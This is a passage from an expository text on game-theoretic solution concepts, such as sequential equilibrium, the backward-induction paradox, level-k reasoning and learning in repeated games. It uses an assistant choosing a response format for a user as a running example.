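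A combination of strategies is completely mixed if it gives every available move a positive probability at every information set. A combination σ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if some sequence of completely mixed combinations converges to σ and, at each information set, the choice σ prescribes is best against every combination in the sequence. Players therefore allow for their own later slips as well as those of others. Halpern and Moses (2018) show in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* that a single combination can replace the sequence if slips in it have infinitesimal probability, meaning positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

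Suppose a user plans to work alone, and to choose prose if they do end up working with the assistant, and that each step of this plan goes wrong independently with a small probability ε. The user then plays In with probability ε and In followed by T with probability ε². After In, the probability of T is ε² / ε = ε, so the assistant should pick R. If the assistant also slips with probability ε, the user gets 1 − ε on average from prose after In, 3ε from a table, and 2 from staying out. The user's plan is therefore best, and Out with R is a perfect equilibrium. In followed by T, with L, is another. Because slips are assumed to be independent, an accidental In gives the assistant no information about the format that follows.

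Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs explicit. Their solution is a pair (μ, σ), called an assessment, where σ gives the strategies and μ gives each player's probabilities, at every information set, for how play got there. A sequential equilibrium meets two conditions:

- *Sequential rationality*, given μ and σ, in the stricter form that also covers information sets a player's own strategy rules out.
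- *Consistency*: (μ, σ) is the limit of a sequence of assessments (μₖ, σₖ) in which every σₖ is completely mixed and Bayes' rule determines μₖ from σₖ.

Slips therefore help determine beliefs, but strategies need to be best only in the limit, once the slips have disappeared. In Halpern and Moses's version, a player's strategy may fall short of the best payoff by an infinitesimal amount in a sequential equilibrium, but not in a perfect equilibrium. The difference seldom affects predictions. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, report that the two concepts coincide for all but exceptional payoffs.

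### Choosing well under every admissible belief

Consistency sometimes leaves beliefs undetermined. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the interface now shows the user three buttons at once (work alone, table with the assistant, and prose with the assistant). A user who means to work alone might hit either of the other two by accident. The probability that the assistant assigns to T after In again depends only on the ratio of the tiny probabilities of these two slips, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. A modeller who wants Out to be an equilibrium can simply assume that slips towards prose are far more common.

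Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that players have no reason to share a belief that the modeller picked in this way. Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires each choice to be best under every consistent belief. Milchtaich proves that a combination of strategies passes this test exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every consistent system of beliefs. In the three-button game, Out fails because no reply is best under every consistent belief. L is wrong if the slip was towards prose, and R is wrong if it was towards a table. Only In-T with L passes, because the assistant then expects In and Bayes' rule settles its belief.

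In the original two-step game, the equilibrium Out with R passes the test. The user's plan already includes prose after In, so the only consistent belief after a slip is that prose is coming. Milchtaich discusses a game of nearly the same form and grants that this equilibrium is questionable, because a player who comes in may well be aiming for the better outcome. A small change in how the analyst draws the user's decision therefore changes the test's result.

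To apply the test, an analyst needs to check only beliefs that explain how play reached a point without unnecessary departures from the strategies. These beliefs also avoid a problem that Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found in sequential equilibrium. In their example, player 2 does not know whether player 1 or player 3 moved first. Both are supposed to quit, which would end the game before player 2's turn. Player 2's equilibrium strategy makes sense only if player 2 believes that either of them might have gone on instead. But one of the two has yet to move, so this belief implies a departure still to come, which conflicts with the assumption that everybody will follow their strategies from now on.

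An agnostic equilibrium may not exist. For example, if working alone were worth 4 to the user in the three-button game, the user would always choose it, but the assistant would still have no format that was best under every belief. Milchtaich's more general solution can leave such choices unspecified, so here it would specify that the user works alone and leave the format open.

Expecting rational choices from now on can still yield sharp predictions. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a seller knows which of two equally likely boxes contains a dollar, and a buyer may open only one. In a conventional equilibrium the seller can earn anything from 0 to 50 cents, because the buyer may treat any unexpected price as a sign that the money is in one particular box. If the buyer may refuse a price only when refusal is reasonable under every admissible belief, the seller must earn exactly 50 cents.

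### When the others' goals are unknown

*Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) extends backwards rationalizability to games in which players have private information, for example about their own payoffs. In each round of elimination, a strategy survives if it is sequentially rational for some conditional probability system under which the player always expects the others to continue as some surviving strategy would. The player must expect this even at points in the game that the surviving strategy could not have led to. After a surprise, the player may believe anything about the others' private information.

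In one of their examples, Ann and Bob each privately own an indivisible good of size 1 or 2. Ann chooses between barter and joint production. Under barter, each may pay a small fee to commit to an exchange, which happens only if both commit. Under joint production, each receives three-quarters of the combined size minus a set-up cost, taken here to be 0.4.

In barter, the owner of a size 2 good cannot gain from an exchange and never commits. The owner of a size 1 good could therefore only swap it for another of size 1 and lose the fee, so she doesn't commit either. If Bob expected production and barter surprises him, he may draw any conclusion about Ann's good, but he still refuses to exchange. Anticipating this, Ann prefers production if her good has size 1, because it gives her at least 1.1. If her good has size 2, production gives her 1.85 when Bob's has size 1 and 2.6 when his has size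 2, so she should choose production if she thinks the probability that Bob's has size 2 is above 0.2. Backwards rationalizability allows her either choice in this case because it does not restrict that probability.

Catonini and Penta prove that this holds generally. They define an interim perfect equilibrium, in which players start with specified beliefs about each other's private information, choose in a sequentially rational way and update by Bayes' rule where they can. After a surprise, their beliefs about private information are unrestricted. A strategy is backwards rationalizable exactly when it appears in such an equilibrium for at least one set of initial beliefs. An analyst who doesn't know what the players believe about each other can therefore rely on the predictions of backwards rationalizability, but cannot safely predict more from this kind of equilibrium. Catonini and Penta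 also prove that backwards rationalizability gives the same predictions from any point onward as it would if the game had begun there, so one can solve a finite game by working back from the end.

The same paper argues that backward-induction reasoning, contrary to a common description, permits a player to regard a surprise as a mistake but does not require it. Catonini and Penta argue that the requirement comes from assuming equilibrium. In an equilibrium without private information, players keep their beliefs about each other's strategies however many departures they see, which the paper calls *belief persistence*, so they must regard every surprise as a mistake. Under backward-induction reasoning alone, the assistant may equally decide that In was deliberate, as long as it expects a sensible choice of format.

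The distinction can affect which moves are reasonable. In one of their games, player 2 expects player 1 to take a safe payoff of 3, but player 1 passes it up. One of player 1's later options pays as much as 9, but player 1 would plan to use it only if too optimistic to plan on taking the safe 3. If player 2 insists that passing up the 3 was a slip, she must rule that option out. If she accepts that player 1 may have had a different plan, the option is possible, and one of her otherwise unreasonable replies becomes reasonable.

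### The cost of setting the past aside

The position suits an assistant that often cannot tell why a user did something. The assistant needs no theory of the user's motives and does not have to find a purpose behind an accidental click. But after a surprising In, the position leaves both formats reasonable, so the assistant still has to judge how likely a table is.

Repeated errors pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose one user in a hundred chooses at random and errs half the time, while the others err once in a hundred moves. By Bayes' rule, a single error raises the probability that a user chooses at random from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. A second error raises it to 96 per cent and a third to more than 99.9 per cent. An assistant with common belief in future rationality would still be certain that the user's fourth move will be a good one. If it thinks the user expects a table,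 it will prepare one. Against a user who chooses the format at random, a table earns the assistant 0.5 on average, whereas prose would earn it 1.5.

Allowing for private information helps only in part, because the assistant can then conclude from the errors that it misunderstood what the user wants, but not that the user chooses badly. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* makes the general objection that blaming every departure on a tremble is logically consistent but empirically doubtful. People and software often make errors that have a lasting cause, such as a misread instruction or a bug, and these errors are likely to recur.

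Some equilibrium theories explain surprising moves in other ways. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) studies equilibria that one can approximate with nearby games. In these games, payoffs differ slightly and a player has a small chance of being a "behavioral type", who follows a fixed pattern whatever the payoffs. One such type could account for a whole run of odd moves, which independent slips could produce only by coincidence.

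## Let a surprise end the belief in rationality

If an assistant was certain that a rational user would work alone, and the user instead chooses In, the assistant can give up its belief that the user is rational. It may then expect either format, or even one that no sensible user would choose, such as the slide deck. On this view, an agent may assume that others are rational when the interaction begins, but it need not keep assuming this after they make a move it had ruled out. Battigalli calls this the "everything-goes" approach. The case for it grew out of an objection to backward induction.

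### The backward-induction paradox

The usual example is the Centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The table gives the payoffs of the four-move version discussed earlier, where each player would stop at every move by backward induction.

| Move | Who decides | Payoffs if that player stops (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
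| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Ann | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Bob | 2, 4 |
| – | Nobody stops | 5, 3 |

Suppose Ann continues at move 1 anyway. Bob's reason for stopping at move 2 is that he expects Ann to stop at move 3, because he thinks she is rational and believes he is rational too. But the argument's assumptions also implied that Bob would never get to move, so at least one of them must be false. It may be one he needs to predict Ann's choice at move 3.

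Let r be the probability Bob now gives to Ann continuing at move 3. Stopping gives him 2. If he continues and plans to stop at move 4, he gets 1 + 3r on average, which is more than 2 when r is above 1/3. Ann can work this out. If she continues and plans to stop at move 3, she gets 3 when Bob continues and 0 when he stops, so she gains by continuing if she thinks he will continue with probability above 1/3. If Ann departs from backward induction, Bob may therefore do so too, and that prospect gives her a reason to depart from it in the first place. This is the backward-induction paradox. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, find the same thresholds of 1/3 in a three-move version and credit the paradox to Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny.

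### Which belief to give up

Some critics emphasize that the premises of backward induction become inconsistent. Cristina Bicchieri's *Self-Refuting Theories of Strategic Interaction* (1989) addresses this problem. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) uses an example to argue that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every possible play of a game. In the Centipede game, the conflict arises if Ann continues at move 1, because she cannot then be both rational and certain that Bob will stop at move 2.

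This inconsistency alone does not give Bob a reason to continue. Under the best-rationalization principle, he gives up one belief about what Ann thinks he believes, keeps his other beliefs, and stops.

The paradox also depends on the claim that the original assumptions don't determine which belief Bob should give up. He might conclude that Ann expects him to continue to the end and is hoping for 5, in which case he should continue. He should also continue if he thinks she chooses carelessly and is likely to do so again, but not if he thinks she slipped once. In lecture slides on a similar three-move game, Pacuit and Roy say that either Ann lacks some belief about Bob's rationality and expectations or she made a mistake. In either case, rationality is not common knowledge, and Bob still has to predict what Ann will do next.

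Stalnaker (1998) argues in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. Two versions of Bob can start with identical beliefs, both certain that Ann will stop at move 1, and differ only in what they would think if she didn't. One would be right to stop at move 2 and the other to continue. Ann's best first move therefore depends on which Bob she thinks she is facing.

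Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that contains rational advice for any player in any situation, and asks whether that advice could ever differ from backward induction. If the book's advice to Ann is to stop at move 1, Bob will need its advice for move 2 only if Ann has ignored the book. In a companion paper of the same year, *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, Reny proposes a weaker form of Kreps and Wilson's sequential rationality, because sequentially rational play is hard to justify in parts of a game that players can reach only by violating sequential rationality.

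Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden objected to the backward-induction argument against cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. The argument assumes that players will believe in each other's rationality in later rounds whatever happened in earlier ones. Pettit and Sugden hold that nothing justifies this assumption. If one player cooperates in the first round, the other has seen something the argument ruled out, and may reasonably expect more cooperation.

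### Common initial belief in rationality

Game theorists make the position precise by restricting beliefs only at the start. Let R be the claim that the other agents are rational, and let μ be an agent's conditional probability system. The agent initially believes in rationality if

μ(R | start) = 1.

Under common initial belief in rationality, every agent is certain at the start that the others are rational, that the others are certain of this at the start, and so on. Strong belief would also require this certainty at every later point compatible with R. Elchanan Ben-Porath analysed common initial belief in rationality for games of perfect information in 1997. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits Ben-Porath and Reny with finding that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction.

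The chain rule still applies, so an agent may give up its belief in R only after a move that it had assigned probability zero.

The matching elimination procedure has two steps:

1. Remove every weakly dominated strategy, once.
2. Then remove strictly dominated strategies repeatedly, until none is left to remove.

This is the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed in 1990. Battigalli shows that the version that exactly matches common initial belief uses the payoff test for justifiable strategies in step 1. That test gives the same result as weak dominance for nearly all payoffs.

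The first test uses weak dominance because a rational agent must choose well even at points it did not expect to reach. Later tests use strict dominance because the theory then limits only which strategies the agent expects at the start. Suppose a strategy does as well as its rivals against everything the agent expects, and worse only after a surprise. The agent may still choose it, because after the surprise it could believe something that makes the strategy best.

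In the Centipede game each player has three strategies.

| | Bob stops at 2 | Bob stops at 4 | Bob never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ann stops at 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Ann never stops | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 |

The weak test removes only Bob's plan never to stop. Stopping at move 4 is at least as good for him in every row, and better in the last. Ann's plan never to stop can then give her only 0 or 2. A random plan that stops at move 1 a quarter of the time and at move 3 otherwise is better for her, averaging 0.25 if Bob stops at move 2 and 2.5 if he stops at move 4. The strict test therefore removes her plan never to stop.

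The procedure ends there. If Ann stops at move 3, Bob does better by stopping at move 2 than at move 4. But if Ann stops at move 1, Bob gets 0 either way, so stopping at move 2 doesn't strictly dominate stopping at move 4. This leaves Ann stopping at move 1 or move 3 and Bob at move 2 or move 4, so play can reach move 3. Applying the weak test a second time would remove Bob's plan to stop at move 4. Ann would then have no reason to continue at move 1, and the result would match that of forward and backward induction.

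The surviving plans can produce the outcome (3, 1) even when both players choose rationally. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at move 1. When she continues instead, he thinks she is equally likely to stop or continue at move 3. Continuing is then worth 2.5 to him on average, more than the 2 from stopping, so he continues. Ann, who thought this likely, stops at move 3 and collects 3. Each player was right to believe at the start that the other was rational, and Bob was wrong only about which rational plan Ann would follow.

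In the outside-option game, the procedure removes only In-B. L and R give the assistant the same payoff if the user works alone, so neither strictly dominates the other. The four surviving strategies are the same as under common belief in future rationality. As in that case, an assistant that uses Bayesian updating can reasonably choose prose only if it had completely ruled out In.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler call the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure "uncontroversial" because it removes only strategies that cannot be rational when everyone believes that everyone is rational and cautious. By caution they mean never treating any of the other agents' strategies as completely impossible. Because the procedure assumes so little, it gives a surprised agent almost no guidance. An assistant that adopts this position needs some other way to judge what a user will do once it no longer thinks the user is rational.

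### Acting irrationally on purpose

If a surprise can end the belief in an agent's rationality, the agent may gain by causing one. Ann, for example, profits from her plan to continue and then stop at move 3 because Bob takes her first move as a sign that she might continue again. Basu's 1988 paper on the paradox is titled *Strategic Irrationality in Extensive Games*.

The plan works only if Bob has not thought of it. Suppose he is initially certain that Ann is rational and that she trusts him to be rational, but thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will try this plan. When she continues, Bayes' rule makes him certain that she is trying it, so he stops at move 2 and she gets 0. An AI system could therefore protect itself against some such manipulation by giving positive probability to deliberate deception before the interaction begins, but it would then have to judge how likely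 deception is compared with real confusion.

Economists have studied this comparison in models of reputation, where irrational behaviour has a small probability from the start. Asheim and Brunnschweiler report that David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that cooperation in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational if one player might be committed to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last choice. Other papers from 1982 showed how a firm could deter competitors by acquiring a reputation for toughness, contrary to the backward-induction prediction.

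In a similar model of the Centipede game, there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann always continues out of habit, and otherwise she is rational. Both players know these odds, but only Ann knows which type she is. In equilibrium, a rational Ann continues at move 1 with probability 2/9. Bob therefore sees her continue 30 per cent of the time, and in a third of those cases she is the habitual type. This makes him indifferent between his two moves. He continues a third of the time, which makes a rational Ann indifferent too.

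A rational Ann gains nothing on average from imitating the habit here. But if the chance that Ann has the habit were above a third, Bob would always continue, so a rational Ann would always continue at move 1 and collect 3. Bob never has to revise a belief in this model, because he already considered everything he sees possible.

Appearing irrational does not always help the user. In the outside-option game, if the user seems to have entered by mistake, the assistant has less reason to expect a table. If the assistant then picks prose, a user who wanted a table gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have got by working alone.

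### Replies to the objection

Defenders of Aumann's theorem can correctly reply that it concerns only what happens when rationality is common knowledge, in which case Ann stops at move 1 and Bob is never surprised. But Ann stops because of what she expects Bob would do if she continued, so what Bob would believe at move 2 matters even if play never gets there. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, observes that deciding what to do requires reasoning about what would happen in situations the agent knows will never arise.

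Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality leads to backward induction, and Stalnaker proved that it does not. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both are right, because they interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Aumann requires Bob's choice at move 2 to be best given what Bob knows about Ann before play begins. Stalnaker requires it to be best given what Bob would believe if he found himself at move 2, when he may have changed his mind about her.

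Other defenders argue that the Centipede game doesn't need such a strong assumption. Broome and Rabinowicz maintain in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) that the argument is valid there and that play ends at the first move. Rabinowicz defends backward induction in *Grappling With the Centipede* for a wider class of games in which it requires each player to end the game immediately. Aumann's 1998 argument, described earlier, also concerns only points that play actually reaches.

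That argument does not conflict with Ann's successful plan, because Aumann assumes knowledge. Players can never discover that something they know is false, but a surprise can overturn a belief, even a true one held with certainty. Clausing (2004) finds in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* that true common belief in rationality before play starts is not enough for backward induction. Clausing restores the result by adding a condition on players' beliefs after revision.

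*Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper, 2009) adds such a condition with stable belief, a belief that survives whatever moves the players observe. It also defines rationality dynamically, so that at each point it concerns only the choices still open. A bad first move shows Bob that Ann was not rational at move 1, but the claim "Ann is rational" can become true afterward because she may still be rational about move 3. If players are rational and it is common knowledge that everyone has a stable belief in rationality, they follow backward induction.

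This answers the charge of inconsistency, because Bob can admit that Ann chose badly and still expect her to choose well later. It does not show that he should expect this, since the stability of his belief is an assumption, and Pettit and Sugden's complaint was that nothing justifies it. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* tries to reconstruct the argument for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a weaker assumption. The players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they don't believe that they won't be. A decision creates a presumption about later behaviour, which stands until something defeats it, but it is open to dispute whether an unexpected move does so.

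Bob could also keep his belief in Ann's rationality and change his mind about what she wants. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, Perea (2004) requires players to believe at every point that the others are choosing optimally, and to revise their beliefs about the others' preferences as little as possible. Suppose Bob thinks Ann expected him to stop at move 2. The smallest revision that explains her first move is that she prefers Bob stopping at move 2 to stopping at move 1 herself. This swaps the two lowest outcomes in her ranking and leaves the others in place. Bob still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops.

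*An abstract approach to reasoning about games with mistaken and changing beliefs* (Löwe and Pacuit, 2008) presents a framework for artificial agents that redo backward induction at every move, using their current beliefs about everyone's preferences. When those beliefs are correct and never change, the agents play the usual backward-induction solution. Otherwise, the outcome depends on a rule for revising beliefs, which the framework's user must choose.

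Their example shows how an incomplete revision can go wrong. Walter, who is married to Sue, is having an affair with her best friend, Mary. He is sure that Mary won't ask him to leave Sue, but she does. He correctly infers that Mary expected him to say yes. But he still believes that Mary would lose Sue's friendship by confessing, so he refuses and assumes that his secret is safe. Mary, who expects Sue to forgive her, tells Sue everything, and Walter loses both of them. He reasoned backwards correctly at every step, but after the surprise he corrected only one of his mistakes.

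### When different agents make the moves

The paradox requires a player who moves more than once, because Bob uses Ann's first move to predict her next one. Asheim and Brunnschweiler examine what changes if a different person makes the later move. In their three-move version, the game ends after move 3 whatever happens. With the payoffs used above, continuing at move 3 would give (2, 4). Suppose a third player, Carol, decides at move 3 and always receives the same payoff as Ann. Carol does better by stopping. If Ann continues unexpectedly, Bob learns something about Ann, but he may have no reason to change his mind about Carol.

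To represent this, Asheim and Brunnschweiler use a ranked list of probability distributions. Bob uses the first until he observes something it gave probability zero, and then moves to the next. Suppose that under the first distribution he is certain that Ann will stop and that Carol would stop too. The second gives probability 1/3 to each of the other three combinations of their strategies. After Ann continues, only two of those are still possible, one in which Carol stops and one in which she continues. Bob gives each probability 1/2 and continues, even though he was certain at first that Carol would stop.

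If Bob's beliefs about Ann and Carol must be independent, this list is not allowed. He thought Carol infinitely more likely to stop than to continue, and he must still think so after seeing what Ann did. He therefore stops at move 2, and Ann stops at move 1. Asheim and Brunnschweiler add this independence requirement to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure and prove that only the backward-induction strategies survive in games of perfect information without relevant payoff ties where every player moves only once. If a player moves more than once, other outcomes may also survive. The 2023 journal version of *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* extends the result to games in which no player moves more than once along any path.

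Theorists disagree about whether to require independence, since an observer can think two people's choices are linked even if they choose separately. Asheim and Brunnschweiler suggest testing this by comparing how people play the two versions of the game, but they know of no experiment that has done so. For an AI system that deals with several others, the answer should depend on what those others have in common. If Ann and Carol were copies of the same model, a fault that made one continue could well affect the other, and Bob would have good reason to let Ann's move change what he expects of Carol.

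## Predict behaviour without assuming full rationality

Each position so far assumes that the other agents are rational and adds a rule about when to keep that assumption. An agent can instead estimate what the others will do from their past behaviour or from a model of imperfect reasoning. If an assistant's records show that 70 per cent of the users who come in pick prose, it should prepare prose, whatever a rational user would have done. Such estimates are hard to form when there are few records or the situation is new.

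### Noisy choice

A common rule in economics and AI research assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If a person expects option a to be worth U(a), they pick it with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, and λ measures how precisely the person chooses. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the best option's probability approaches 1. Economists call this the logit rule. AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, and some use it to model the fallible person to whom a machine might defer.

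In the outside-option game, suppose the user thinks the assistant will pick L with probability q. After In, a table is worth 3q to the user and prose 1 − q, so the probability of a table is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4q − 1))).

The assistant should pick L when p is above 3/4, which requires λ(4q − 1) to be above about 1.1. If q is 0.5, a user with λ = 1 picks a table 73 per cent of the time, so the assistant should choose prose. A user with λ = 2 picks a table 88 per cent of the time, so the assistant should choose a table. If q is below 1/4, the user is more likely to pick prose, and greater precision makes this more likely still. In that case, the user came in by mistake and then chose a format sensibly.

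An assistant that doesn't know q can treat In as evidence about it. Suppose λ is 2, half of all users think L has probability 0.9, and the other half think it has probability 0.1. The optimistic users choose In 80 per cent of the time and the pessimistic ones 13 per cent. After In, the assistant should be 86 per cent sure the user is an optimist and 89 per cent sure of a table. This resembles forward induction, except that the conclusion is probabilistic. An assistant that is also unsure of λ can learn from repeated errors that a user is careless, which an assistant with common belief in future rationality could not do.

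Every move has positive probability under this rule, so Bayes' rule always applies. But the answer depends on λ and on the assumed spread of expectations, and a value of λ estimated from everyday choices may be wrong for unusual ones. The predictions also depend on how the analyst lists the options. If the interface had two identical buttons for prose, the probability of a table for the user with λ = 2 and q = 0.5 would fall from 88 to 79 per cent.

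### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models assume that people reason about each other for only a few steps. A level-0 agent does not reason strategically, and modellers usually assume it picks at random. A level-1 agent gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2023) treat level 0 purely as a belief held by level-1 agents, since these models usually assume that no real level-0 agents exist. They say they don't know how the levels relate to what happens in the brain. Researchers have still used such levels to measure how far language models reason.

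Suppose first that the user has already come in and only the formats remain to be chosen. Against a random partner, each side does best with its own favourite, so a level-1 user picks a table and a level-1 assistant picks prose. At level 2 each side picks the other's favourite, and at level 3 each picks its own again. Two agents at the same level therefore never match, however high that level is, but a level-2 assistant always matches a level-1 user. Schipper and Zhou trace this pattern to a 1928 example by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty try to outguess each other about where Holmes will leave a train.

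In a sequential game, a move can show that the other agent is not at the assumed level of reasoning. Schipper and Zhou propose "strong level-k" thinking for such cases. At every information set, a level-k agent assumes that the others have the highest level below k that could have led there. If no level below k could have led there, the agent falls back on its belief about level 0. The rule adapts the best-rationalization principle to agents who can only imagine others less sophisticated than themselves.

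They apply it to the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. The table shows the result with the running example's payoffs, where working alone is worth 2 to the user, and then with that value lowered to 1.2.

| Level | User, if Out is worth 2 | Assistant | User, if Out is worth 1.2 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out | R | In-T | R |
| 2 | Out | R | Out | L |
| 3 and above | Out | R | In-T | L |

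A level-1 user expects a random partner, so coming in and picking a table is worth 1.5 on average. If working alone is worth 2, the user stays out. When a level-2 assistant sees the user come in, it concludes that the user is not at level 1, expects a random format and picks R. A level-2 user expects the assistant to pick R and stays out, and the same reasoning repeats at every higher level.

If working alone is worth only 1.2, a level-1 user chooses In, aiming for a table, so a level-2 assistant picks L. A level-2 user expects a level-1 assistant to pick R, so the user chooses Out. A level-3 assistant therefore expects Out, but if it sees In, it can still attribute the move to a level-1 user, and it picks L. From level 3 on, the outcome matches the prediction of extensive-form rationalizability.

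Extensive-form rationalizability gives that prediction for any value of Out between 1 and 3, whereas the prediction of strong level-k thinking changes at 1.5. Schipper and Zhou regard this sensitivity as a problem for experiments, which can control payments but not how much people value them. They also see it as a benefit, because it gives strong level-k thinking testable predictions that extensive-form rationalizability lacks.

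In backward level-k thinking, another extension of level-k that some economists have applied to Centipede games, an agent keeps its assumption about the other agent's level even after a move that contradicts it. A level-2 assistant would still assume the user is level 1, expect them to pick a table, and reply with L. Under strong level-k thinking, it would reply with R.

In Lin and Palfrey's *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games* (2022), each agent starts with probabilities over all the levels below its own and updates them during play. Suppose Out is worth 1.2 and a level-2 assistant thinks that a third of users are at level 0 and the rest at level 1. A level-0 user chooses In half the time and then picks a format at random, while a level-1 user always chooses In and then a table. After In, the assistant assigns probability 0.9 to a table and picks L. If Out is worth 2, level-1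 users never choose In, so after In the assistant is certain that the user is at level 0, and the assistant picks R.

All these models depend on what level 0 does, and "at random" can mean more than one thing. *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form* (Battigalli, 2023) gives an example. Player 1 can stop, so that both players get 2, or let player 2 continue. Player 2 must then choose correctly between two options, twice in a row, for both to get 7. Any mistake gives both 0. If player 2 chooses at random each time, they succeed a quarter of the time, so continuing is worth 1.75 on average and a level-1 player stops. If player 2 instead makes a single random choice among the three possible results, they succeed a third of the time, so continuing is worth 2.33 and the level-1 player continues. An assistant could thus change its behaviour because a designer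 had merged two screens into one, even though the user faced the same possibilities.

Schipper and Zhou prove that in games with simultaneous moves, a suitable belief about level 0 can justify any rationalizable action at level 1. So a level-k model has predictive power of its own only if the modeller fixes that belief before looking at the data.

### Learning from experience

When the same agents meet repeatedly, each can learn how the others behave without a theory of how they reason. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learning can lead to equilibrium. Each player starts with probabilities over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule and gives a best reply. The argument has three steps:

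1. Every player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which here means that they give positive probability to anything that has positive probability of happening.
2. A theorem about Bayesian updating then implies that the players' forecasts become accurate along the path that play actually takes.
3. Best replies to accurate forecasts are nearly best replies to what the others really do, so play comes close to an equilibrium.

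The other players may be learning too, and their behaviour may change from round to round. The theorem allows for this because a strategy for the repeated game specifies how a player responds to every possible history, and a fixed learning rule is one such strategy.

The first step is harder than it looks. John Nachbar showed that players often cannot hold beliefs broad enough to learn each other's strategies and also reply optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman argued in 2022 that they need to reply optimally only along the actual path of play, but he found a class of games in which learning and optimal replies conflict even there. These include games in which each player wants to outguess the other, like that of Holmes and Moriarty.

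Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the theory to language-model agents without extra training. Such agents choose somewhat randomly, so Kang does not assume that they give exact best replies. In each round, an agent draws one hypothesis about the other's strategy according to its current probabilities, and gives a best reply to that hypothesis. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from this shortcut is at most

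D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

where p(g) is the probability of hypothesis g. D is the chance that two separate draws would differ. If an agent gives one hypothesis 0.9 and another 0.1, D is 0.18, and it falls to about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Kang assumes that the game repeats indefinitely, that everyone sees all past actions, and that the game is outside Norman's problematic class. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the other's true strategy. With experience, its belief must eventually concentrate on the truth, or on hypotheses that are equivalent for choosing its own future actions. Agents must also carry out the plans they select. Under these assumptions, with probability one, play stays close to an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game from some round onward. In a related theorem, agents that predict only the next move and reply to it reach an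 equilibrium of the single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

The simulations used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, in five repeated games that included the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kang compared three procedures: choosing a move directly with reasoning mode off, predicting the other copy's next move and then responding to it, and the sampling procedure described above. Kang ran each one 20 times per game, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

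| Share of late rounds that match | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Sample a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% in all five | 100% in all five |
| A specified cooperative pattern | 0% in all five | 0% in all five | 99.5–100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

These results support the theory's distinction between short-sighted prediction and planning, but they are weaker evidence that agents can learn about strangers. The program gave the model a list of possible strategies and worked out which plan did best against the one it sampled. In the cooperative tests, the prompt also described the desired pattern and included an instruction for each agent to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore presents these as tests of whether an agent can carry out a cooperative strategy once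 it has favourable beliefs. Separately built agents would have to acquire those beliefs another way.

### What experience leaves untested

Players also learn little about points that play never reaches. Suppose the outside-option game repeats and the user believes that the assistant picks its format at random each time. The user expects at most 1.5 from coming in, so they always work alone and never see anything that contradicts the belief. The assistant might pick L every time, in which case the user could have got 3 by coming in. The learning theorem still holds, because the user also works alone in the equilibrium where the assistant picks R.

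If the user came in after a thousand rounds of working alone, the assistant would be no better off, because it would have seen Out a thousand times but never what the user does after coming in. It would have to rely on its initial beliefs or on data from other users. Experiments would help, but the user would have to risk getting 0 to find out what the assistant does.

### False beliefs that keep justifying themselves

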